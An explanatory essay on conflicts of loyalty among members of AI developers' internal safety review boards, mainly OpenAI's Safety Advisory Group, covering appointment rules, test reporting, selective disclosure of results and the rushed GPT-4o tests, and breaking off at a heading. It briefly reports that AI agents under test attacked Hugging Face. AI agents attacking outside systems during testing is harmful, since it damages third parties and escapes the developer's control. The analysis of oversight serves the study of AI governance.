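# Conflicted Loyalties on AI Developers' Internal Safety Review Boards

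## What safety review boards do and how loyalties conflict

A safety review board is a standing group inside an AI developer (a company that trains AI models) that reviews the severe risks a model might pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The board advises on, or decides, the model's training, internal use or release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders, does this work. Board members usually hold another job in the same company, many of them in the product or research unit whose work they are judging, so they may be advising on a close colleague's launch or their own.

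### From test report to launch decision

OpenAI has published its procedure for safety decisions, though other developers may work differently. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a technical team first runs automated tests on the model. The company sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, and a score above it means the model may have a dangerous capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the SAG reads. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or deliberate attacks on the model by human experts.

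If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The SAG then recommends the launch, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and that includes accepting the residual risk. Above the executive, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board of directors can review the decision, and the directors can reverse it. (The directors are a different body from the safety review board, despite the shared word.)

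OpenAI (2023) set out this chain of authority in December 2023, in the first, "beta" version of the framework. The SAG advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the directors can overrule that decision. The 2025 version added the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the deep dive. Under the 2023 rules, the testing team instead had to send a monthly report to the SAG, the executives and the directors, so the directors did not depend on the SAG to hear from the testers.

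Reviews can also happen outside a launch. The 2025 framework also covers existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, and agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that are a substantial advance but are used only within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A board member may therefore judge the same project several times, and each time colleagues will have put more work into it.

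Most of this work requires judgment. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and its standard for safeguards is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no number given. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European Union law, the company commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, so discretion can lead to more caution. But discretion also makes it easier for a member's divided loyalties to influence the decision than if a test score settled the matter.

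### Boards that advise and boards that can block

The SAG is an advisory board. An executive overrides it by deciding against its advice, and bypasses it by deciding without a review that the rules require. An executive who goes ahead without the SAG has not necessarily broken a rule, because OpenAI lets its leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster".

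A blocking board, by contrast, can stop a launch by refusing its consent. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. They are writing about ethics boards, a broader category, but their reasoning also applies to safety review boards. Managers who give their own employees a veto can take it back or disband the board.

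An external board is more likely to have real power, because it can be a separate legal entity with a contract that binds the company. Even then, the company can refuse to comply and face liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues identified only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not model releases. Outside members without such powers may have little recourse except to resign. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board of eleven people. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned.

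Some arrangements fall between the two. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations that evaluate the company's models and safeguards from within. It is hard for outsiders to tell what kind of board many developers have, if any. Stelling, Murray and colleagues read twelve companies' published safety policies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and reported that it was not clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

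### Loyalty and money

A board member has a conflict of loyalty when the duty to give candid safety advice conflicts with an obligation to a unit, manager, project or colleague. This is one kind of conflict of interest. Another arises when a member could gain financially, such as from a rise in the value of company shares.

A board member who sold every share and drew a fixed salary would have no financial conflict, but would still return after the meeting to a desk beside the people whose launch the board had just held up, so a conflict of loyalty could remain. Shares give everyone who owns them roughly the same incentive, so a company cannot dilute it by choosing members from different units. Loyalties differ from member to member, so some of them may cancel out. This section treats promotion as a matter of loyalty because, although it brings money, it depends on the good opinion of a particular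 person.

Calling a member conflicted describes their position and does not accuse them of anything. A member can have a serious conflict and still give excellent advice, so whether the conflict changed the advice is a separate question of fact.

### A five-member board

Imagine a developer that has promised customers a new model in ten days. The model writes and runs code. It scored close to the threshold on one automated test of its hacking ability, and testers have found a way around one of the safeguards. A proper retest would take three weeks. The chief executive, who will make the final decision, has asked the safety review board for advice. The board has five members, from product, research, safety, security and legal.

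The product member's conflict comes from their home unit, which negotiated the launch date, has quarterly targets that depend on it, and will want to know what the member said in the meeting. The safety member has a similar but less obvious conflict. Their team built the safeguard that the testers got around, so advice that the safeguards are inadequate is also criticism of their own team. A home unit's interests can also favor delay. If the security unit would have to clean up after a break-in, its member has a reason to want the three-week delay whatever the residual risk is.

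The research member led the project that trained the model, and would still be tied to that work after a transfer to another unit. Someone who has spent a year on a model has explanations ready for a worrying test result. Some of those explanations will be correct, which makes the problem harder, because the research member is best placed to spot a faulty test but also has the most reason to hope that it is faulty.

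The security member's difficulty is the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. Suppose the executive at the top of that line also runs product, and the security member is up for promotion in the spring. The member can feel pressure even if nobody makes a threat. Schuett and colleagues note that members of an internal board have less protection from repercussions if they argue for unwelcome measures, and the security member presumably knows this.

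The legal member's term on the board ends next month, and the chief executive decides who stays, so the member is beholden to the person who receives the advice. OpenAI's leadership likewise appoints the members of the SAG and then decides on their recommendations. An executive may choose advisers for their frankness, but a member who wants another term has to guess whether this executive did.

In a group this small, a few such ties can decide the outcome. If two members change sides, a four-to-one vote for the retest becomes a three-to-two vote for the launch. Schuett and colleagues write that conflicts of interest could have an outsized effect on smaller boards.

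### Why developers still want insiders

The obvious remedy is to replace all five with outsiders. Developers have reasons not to, and some of them are good.

One advantage of insiders is their technical knowledge. To judge whether the near-miss on the hacking test means anything, a member has to know how the team ran the test and what the model could do with better tools. Few people outside the leading companies know this, and those who do tend to have other commitments. Insiders also learn things through their network in the company and their familiarity with its habits, while an external board depends on public information and whatever the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues regard this easier access to information as the main advantage of internal boards.

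Board members who work at the company can also help get safeguards built. The board usually has options besides delaying or launching. In the example, it might recommend a launch to a small group of vetted customers while engineers repair the weak safeguard. The product member knows whether the customers would accept that, and the safety member knows how long the repair will take and can assign people to it the same afternoon. An outsider could recommend the same plan without knowing whether it was possible.

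However, these advantages come from the same relationships as the conflicts. The research member knows the model well because it is their own project. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and expect that members of an internal board would find it much harder to take an adversarial role and talk openly about risks. They compare design options through argument and examples, so they don't estimate how much candour a company loses for the information it gains. A developer can also combine insiders with outside experts. OpenAI allows the SAG to seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, which helps with technical knowledge, but the insiders still decide when to ask.

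### What an effect on advice would look like

An effect on advice is the difference between what a member advises and what the same member would have advised without the tie. Nobody can observe the second half of that comparison directly. What an observer can look for is a trace, and on the five-member board it might take any of these forms:

- **A changed risk rating.** The research member privately thought the residual risk was serious and calls it moderate in the meeting.
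- **A softer condition.** The safety member's draft limited the launch to vetted customers. The final text asks the company to "monitor use closely".
- **Silence.** The security member has read about the way around the safeguard, thinks it matters, and does not bring it up.
- **Delay.** The legal member has doubts and raises them on the evening before the launch, when acting on them costs the most. Where executives can decide without the board, late advice may amount to no advice.
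- **A changed vote.** The product member meant to vote for the retest and votes for the launch.

Each of these also has innocent explanations. A rating may change because somebody made a good argument. A condition may be softened because OpenAI asks the SAG to aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. The security member may have kept quiet because a colleague had already made the point. A single changed rating therefore proves little. A more informative test would have each member write down a rating before the meeting, then check whether members with a tie to the launch shift their ratings further in favour of launching than members without one, given the same evidence. Silence would still be the hardest to detect, because minutes record what people said.

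Published material about AI developers falls far short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and found a median of 18%, but they caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning and to giving employees a summary of the group's recommendations on request, subject to limits for sensitive information. Such a summary would not show who had changed their mind during the deliberations.

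Court cases may eventually reveal more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state has yet to prove its allegations. Even if it does, a finding about the company's culture would not show how much a particular loyalty changed a particular piece of advice.

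To measure that, a researcher needs the members' separate opinions, a record of their ties, and enough similar decisions to compare. A developer makes few major launches in a year and has obvious reasons to keep the opinions private. Much of the usable evidence therefore has to come from medicine, auditing, aviation and banking, which offer far more repeated judgements, many of them open to study by outside researchers. Some cases from these fields are more comparable to review boards than others. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company has a financial conflict, and findings about those fees may not apply to a researcher judging her own model. A co-pilot who hesitates to correct the captain is closer to the security member's position, but may have only seconds to speak, while the board has ten days.

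## Who sits on the boards and who appoints them

Every member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the chief executive for another term, as the legal member did in the five-member example. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the chief executive delegate, so one person could in principle appoint the members and another decide on launches, though both would presumably still answer to the chief executive.

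An executive who is accountable for the residual risk has a reason to appoint board members who can spot it. But the same executive is also accountable for the launch date, and so has conflicting interests when choosing members.

### What "cross-functional" leaves open

OpenAI has described the membership of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) several times without specifying which units the members come from. In December 2023, it presented the group as a way to bring together expertise from across the company. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called it a "cross-functional body". On 15 April 2025, OpenAI described the SAG in its updated framework as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders" and in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders".

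The word "safety" makes a large difference here, because a group of company leaders could include the executive who runs the product, while a group of safety leaders might include nobody responsible for sales or launch dates. Even a group made up only of safety leaders could be called "cross-functional", because OpenAI has several safety teams that do different jobs. In the February update, OpenAI listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures severe risks, research teams that work on safety and alignment (making models reliably follow human intent), and platform safety teams that write the usage policies and act against people who break them.

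OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 allows the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to propose changes to the framework, along with the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. These officers are likely candidates for SAG membership, but the framework does not specify which of them, if any, are members. They may all be outside the group, or they may be members who can also propose changes on their own.

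If the shorter description is right and every SAG member is a safety leader, no member has a product leader's conflict. The members would still have a conflict as safety leaders, because their teams build the safeguards that the group judges. They could also share a manager with the people who trained the model, since OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

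### Appointment, terms and the chair

The table below lists OpenAI's April 2025 rules and the points the framework does not cover. OpenAI may cover some of those points elsewhere, for instance in a general policy on employees' conflicts of interest.

| Matter | Rule since April 2025 | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Company leaders from several functions | Names, number and home units |
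| Appointment | The chief executive or a delegate appoints | Qualifications, and whether anyone else has to agree |
| Term | One year, renewable | Any limit on renewals, and whether all terms end together |
| Removal | No rule | Whether leadership can remove a member mid-term |
| Chair | Leadership appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions; OpenAI expects the role to rotate | How often it rotates, and whether members vote |
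| Conflicts of loyalty | No rule | Whether members declare their ties or recuse themselves |
| Power to block a launch | None; leadership can decide without the group | Whether leadership has to explain why it did so |

OpenAI gives two sensible reasons for the one-year term. Reappointing members keeps knowledge and experience in the group, and appointing new ones brings in "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation may also weaken loyalties, since a member who has approved five versions of a product has more to defend than a new one.

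Short renewable terms let leadership replace the whole board within a year by letting terms run out, without dismissing anyone. Suppose a member objects to a launch in March and is not reappointed in June. Leadership may have been reacting to the objection, or it may have wanted a biologist instead. Neither the member nor the remaining colleagues, who have to decide how to handle the next launch, can tell which. Requiring leadership to give reasons for each change would help, but only if people believed the reasons.

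How much pressure this creates depends on how much the member values the seat. A member who loses it probably keeps their ordinary job and salary, so the threat is smaller than the one the security member faced from an executive who controlled their promotion. Some members might even be relieved to lose the seat. But the two pressures add up when the executive who fills the seats also heads the member's reporting line. In a group of company leaders, the chief executive is only a few steps above any member.

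The rule about the chair could matter more than the rule about terms. Under the framework, the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". This could mean that the chair decides only when the members cannot agree, or that the members advise and the chair decides. OpenAI has published no voting rule that would exclude the second reading.

Apply that to the five-member board, with the research member as chair. The other four want the three-week retest. On the narrow reading they prevail, and the group recommends a retest. On the broad reading the chair can recommend the launch, and the group's recommendation then depends on the loyalties of the person who led the project. It no longer helps that the ties of the other members partly cancel out. (The reverse can happen too. A chair with no tie to the launch could hold out against four members who have one.)

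Letting the chair decide prevents deadlock and makes clear who was responsible for the group's advice. It also means that the choice of chair deserves more care than the choice of any other member. Under OpenAI's framework, however, leadership appoints the chair in the same way as everyone else, with no extra requirements.

The chair, who has the most power over the SAG's advice, also works more closely than the other members with leadership, which receives that advice. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report, and the chair is then supposed to coordinate with leadership on the immediate response. That coordination is probably unavoidable in an emergency.

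### What the SAG can decide for itself

The SAG cannot stop a launch, but OpenAI gives it the authority to approve threat models, which are accounts of how a particular capability could lead to severe harm. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision.

That last power is easy to overlook, but it could be very useful to a member with divided loyalties. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and people can disagree in good faith about what counts as unexpected. If the SAG decides that an update falls outside the framework, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report and the question of residual risk never comes up. A member who wanted to help a colleague's launch might therefore achieve more by arguing early on that the model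 is a minor update than by arguing later that its risks are acceptable. The early argument would also attract less attention, because an outsider would see it as a question of classification.

The rule against filibusters limits these powers by letting leadership decide without the SAG. It addresses a reasonable worry, that a group might hold up a launch by never finishing its review, but it is much broader than necessary. OpenAI could have set a deadline and let leadership go ahead once it had passed. Without that condition, the rule also lets an executive who expects unwelcome advice decide before it arrives.

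Even if leadership decides without the SAG, a model with a "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, must have sufficient safeguards before release. The SAG's job is to assess whether it does. An executive deciding without the group would have to make that judgement on some other basis, which the framework does not specify.

OpenAI's request for targeted, non-disruptive advice seems harmless as long as members agree about the risk. For example, if a limited release to vetted customers and a three-week delay would both reduce the risk enough, the group should recommend the limited release because it is less disruptive.

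The request matters when members disagree about whether the milder measure is enough. In the five-member example, the product member can point out that a limited release is less disruptive and that the rules favour it. The safety member must then show within ten days that a limited release would leave too much risk, when the test result is close to the threshold. So the rule can shift the burden of proof towards those who want delay, even though it still requires the advice to mitigate severe harm. It also gives members with a tie to the launch a respectable argument, which they may sincerely believe. OpenAI has no matching instruction for the group to prefer the more cautious option when the evidence is unclear, though the company has sometimes leaned that way when judging thresholds.

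### The rules now in force

OpenAI has published much about safety governance since April 2025, but none of it appears to have replaced the membership rules. When it released the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*'s appendix, which contains the appointment rules, for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

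The newer document adds a second set of directors. OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee severe risks for European purposes, responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. Those directors have no stated role in choosing the SAG's members.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). This followed the July attack on Hugging Face and the company's conclusion that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, to codify the company's practices for the training stage. It is unclear whether this is the rewritten *Preparedness Framework* or a separate document. No new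 version of the *Preparedness Framework* seems to have appeared by the middle of November 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, the April 2025 rules are still in force.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, hints at a change in the SAG's role. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The 2025 rules are firmer, making the SAG responsible for reviewing the relevant reports on each deployment that the framework covers. The two statements are compatible if the November wording also includes decisions that never had to go to the SAG, such as those made early in training. But if "may" ends up in the rewritten framework and applies to launches, the SAG will have lost its guaranteed place in the process, and its membership will matter less.

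Under the 2025 rules, leadership also decides whether to change the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the standard process to the chief executive or a delegate for a final decision. A chief executive who disliked the rules on appointments could change them over the group's objection, subject to review by the directors.

Californian law probably adds little force to OpenAI's appointment rules. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The framework OpenAI publishes for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, only refers to the appointment rules. Even if a court treated those rules as part of the framework, it is hard to think of an appointment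 that would break them, because leadership can appoint almost anyone inside the company for a year and can make decisions without the people it appoints.

### A board shared by two companies

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review releases of GPT-4-era models, so it included people from both companies.

Drawing members from both companies eases the security member's problem, because members can criticize the other company's plans more freely than their own company's. A Microsoft employee does not depend on OpenAI's chief executive for promotion, and can tell an OpenAI research leader that a test was inadequate without having to face the same person in the next budget round. An OpenAI employee has the same freedom with Microsoft's managers.

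Joint membership does much less to solve the product member's problem. Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, so its members could have colleagues waiting for the same release. Two companies that both want a launch don't check each other the way a buyer and a seller do. A joint board is most useful when the partners' interests differ, for example when one wants to release a model and the other would bear most of the blame if it failed.

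A joint board may also introduce a new loyalty. A member who objects in a joint meeting does so in front of a business partner, and may feel that they should have raised doubts about their own company's work in an internal meeting the day before. It is unknown whether anyone on the DSB felt this way. If members do, that would be a reason to ask for their views in writing before they meet.

### How seven companies compare on paper

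A comparison across the industry has to start from what companies have put in writing. Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve safety frameworks includes scores for governance. The conclusions those scores can support depend on how the researchers produced them.

The study's criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Researchers scored each company on each criterion using a seven-step scale, including 0% if its framework did not address the criterion, 25% if it did so partially and with little detail, 75% if it was detailed with minor gaps, and 100% if it could hardly be better. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher drafted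 the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more checked them all for consistency. The study includes the reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

One criterion concerns a dedicated executive risk officer. The table shows the results on that criterion for seven of the twelve companies, along with their governance and overall scores.

| Company | Executive risk officer | Governance score | Overall score |
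|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Similar position, described in detail (75%) | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | None credited | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | Related role, mentioned without detail (25%) | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | None credited | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | None credited | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | None credited | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | None credited | 12% | 20% |

The twelve companies' median score for an executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for internal audit, the company function that checks whether risk controls work and reports to the directors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks largely lack mechanisms for independent oversight, and note that such mechanisms help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

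A company without a risk officer may still have people in charge of safety. OpenAI got no credit on this criterion, yet its framework mentions a leader of the safety organization who oversees the procedures together with the SAG, and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems. Those people presumably do much of what a risk officer would do. But OpenAI's framework did not describe an executive with a defined responsibility for risk, and an outsider would need that description to ask whether the executive was free to object.

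Anthropic is the exception because it has a single Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks as models become more capable. Board members' ties may partly offset one another, but an officer who acts alone has nobody to offset theirs. If that officer also led a research unit, they would have a conflict of interest in every judgement about that unit's models.

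A single risk officer is easier to hold accountable than a board. If five board members sign a cautious-sounding compromise, it may be impossible to find out who weakened it, but when an officer signs alone, colleagues and directors know whom to question, and the officer knows this. An officer can also work on risk full-time if the company allows it, which board members with another job cannot do. Whether the officer is less conflicted than a board depends mainly on who can dismiss the officer and whether the officer holds a second post.

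The 75% figure also applies to an older version of the policy. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, and finished before Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Their scores do not show whether the officer's position became stronger or weaker in version 3.

The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the strongest provision on each governance criterion from its competitors would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any of the other three areas. For most of the criteria, some developer has already written something usable, so not knowing how to write such rules is a weak excuse for low scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier because companies can borrow from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still have to be invented.

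However, the scores are sensitive to wording. Google DeepMind ranks last of the seven on governance and slightly behind Meta overall. But AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on more than their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. Google DeepMind's framework contained more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. A low score is therefore good evidence that a company has promised little, but much weaker evidence that it does little in practice.

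The study has a conflict of interest of its own, which its authors disclose. They work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that helped write the safety framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. G42 came third overall and second on governance, with 38%. Siméon Campos, who led the work on the proposal behind the criteria, is also one of the study's authors. A framework written with help from the people who designed the test would be likely to do well on it, even if everyone scored it honestly. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, and readers can check the published reasoning.

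The study's most important limit is still that it grades written commitments rather than conduct. A developer with a strong board that it has never described in public would score badly, while one that ignores its own excellent framework would score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

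The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can get credit for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the necessary independence. Similarly, a framework could describe a risk officer's post in detail, including its duties and a deputy, and the company could then appoint someone whose bonus depends on the next launch.

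## How product and research units shape the evidence

Even if the developer in the five-member example replaced the whole board with people who had no ties to the launch, the new members would still depend on others for their evidence. The board knows about the near-miss on the hacking test because somebody ran the test and reported the score, and about the way around the safeguard because testers found it and wrote it down. If those people had run an easier test, run out of time or left the finding out, a board without conflicts of interest might have recommended the launch in good faith.

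A unit with a stake in the launch can shape the board's evidence without lying. Someone has to decide which tests to run and what to put in the report, and people in that unit are often the best qualified to do so.

### How the reports reach the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* specifies who reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report but not who writes them. The preparedness team was responsible for measuring severe risks at the time, so it presumably wrote at least the Capabilities Report. It would have needed help from the research unit, which has the model, and from the teams that build the safeguards.

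Someone first has to decide whether the model needs a review. OpenAI usually asks for no extra safety measures when engineers shrink or fine-tune a model that was already below the "High" threshold. The SAG settles unclear cases, but only if someone notices that a case is unclear and tells the group, and the person who knows an update best often wants to ship it.

The testers then have to decide how hard to push the model. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the most that a capable attacker could get out of it, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, which may have to be made specially. If the research unit supplies a weaker version, or the testers have no time to build good tools, the score will be too low even though nobody has falsified anything. OpenAI acknowledges that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound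 on what a model can do, but the SAG still needs to know how far above that bound the model's true ability might be.

A unit cannot move an automated test's indicative threshold after seeing the score, but it can still dispute what the score means. OpenAI cautions in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that a model can pass such a test without having reached the capability threshold. This caution is sensible because tests can be faulty, but the research member's colleagues have much more reason to look for faults in a test that gave a worrying result than in one that gave a reassuring result. If people check only the worrying results for errors, the report will be too optimistic even when every correction is right.

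A Safeguards Report allows more freedom. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and sets a threshold for success, but doesn't commit to setting that threshold before testing starts. Its suggested measures include how often attackers succeed with given resources and how quickly the company patches a known jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). In the five-member example, the safety team could truthfully report that it had closed the gap within two hours. The board might learn more from an estimate of how many similar gaps the testers would find in another week.

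Authors can also reuse earlier safeguards. OpenAI expects that most launches may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Reusing them saves work but can carry a gap in one report into the next.

OpenAI asks that a Safeguards Report include "notable limitations", which can help the SAG decide whether to request more tests. But SAG members are unlikely to request any unless something in the report makes them suspect a problem.

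### What a board can infer from silence

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one side can withhold evidence but cannot easily fake it. A test result is this kind of evidence, unlike a board member's private opinion, which nobody can check.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom imagined a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it, and a buyer who is aware of this. A seller with the best product will prove it, so the buyer infers that any silent seller has something worse. That gives the seller of the second-best product a reason to prove its quality too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by proving it. The buyer can then infer bad news from silence, so the seller gains nothing by hiding it.

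Ronald Dye changed one assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) by supposing that investors cannot tell whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look like one with no news, so some bad news stays hidden.

To apply this to a safety review board, suppose that 20 of every 100 models are unsafe and that one test always gives the right answer. The unit reports a good result and hides a bad one. If it has not run the test, it has nothing to report. The board knows all this, but when the unit reports nothing about a model, the board cannot tell whether the unit hid a bad result or never ran the test.

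If the unit runs the test half the time, it reports good results for 40 of the 80 safe models. The board hears nothing about the other 40 or about any of the 20 unsafe ones. So 20 of the 60 silent cases are unsafe, and silence should raise the board's estimate from 20% to 33%. The general formula, where p is the prior chance that the model is unsafe and q is the chance that the unit ran the test, is:

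chance of an unsafe model, given silence = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

| Chance that the unit ran the test | Safe models reported | Safe models not reported | Unsafe models not reported | Board's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The bottom row is Milgrom's result. In the rows above it, hiding a bad result helps the unit, because seeing it would make the board certain that the model was unsafe. With a 50% chance of testing, hiding the result lowers the board's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe to 33%.

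The board would also find it hard to accuse the unit of hiding a failure. In the 50% row, the unit ran no test in 50 of the 60 silent cases and hid a failure in only ten. In the 90% row, it hid a failure in 18 of 28. A board that trusted the unit to report everything would do even worse, because it would take silence to mean no test had been run and leave its estimate at 20%.

Real units are probably more candid than this one. Several people usually know about a bad result, any of them might raise it, and a unit that conceals a failure can expect trouble if the model later causes harm. But real tests give less clear-cut answers, which makes a bad result easier to explain away. The percentages are therefore only an illustration, but the board still needs to know which tests people ran as well as which results they reported.

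### Registers of required tests

Before testing starts, a register would list every test that a model must undergo. The testers would log each run, including failed and abandoned ones. If a result was missing, the board would know that somebody had skipped the test or withheld its result, and could refuse to recommend the launch until it received the result.

The register needs both the list and the log. With only a log, a unit that expected a bad result could skip the test and truthfully record that it had done so. The board's estimate would stay at 20%, and if the board was willing to accept that, skipping the test would be the unit's safest choice.

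Logging every run matters because a unit can repeat a test until it gets a result it likes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run, and the runs are independent. If the unit runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring report rises to 66%.

OpenAI already has part of this system, because every covered model goes through the automated tests. The SAG should therefore easily spot a missing score if it has the full list. Deep dives are optional, so a missing one proves little. For outside assessors, OpenAI has accepted a rule against selective disclosure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company is not allowed to ask Apollo Research to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety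 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. Omissions should be easier to find when the writer has to argue that the evidence covers every important risk. But the writer is still arguing for a conclusion, so the board would want someone else to look for omissions.

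### GPT-4o and the one-week test

Haste and conflicted loyalty can leave similar gaps in the evidence. Either can favor a launch, because a test that nobody ran cannot delay it. How the testers handled the gap is a better clue to its cause. The board can take a missing laboratory study into account if the testers wrote that they had no time for it. A conflict of loyalty becomes a much better explanation if they dropped the test they most expected the model to fail and did not mention it.

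OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 looks more like haste. That July, The Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risk to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers completed the tests in one week. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model.

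A representative of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

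The fallback plan was a good idea because it made bad news easier to report. A tester with an alarming result would only have had to ask the company's leaders to switch versions, whereas without the plan the tester might have had to stop a launch that the leaders wanted. The team also deserves credit for warning the SAG that its review would be rushed, though the warning did not give the SAG time to order a deep dive.

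OpenAI's other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 external testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. This supports the company's statement that it tested the model extensively, but some of that work came after the May launch and could not have informed the decision to launch. It also doesn't address the complaint about the week of catastrophic-risk tests.

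No one in the article alleged that anyone had hidden or softened a result, and employees expected the model to pass. The pressure they described came from leaders at the top of the testers' own reporting line. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Even if everyone was candid, a week left less time for follow-up tests, so finding no bad results was weaker evidence that the model was safe.

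### The sycophantic update

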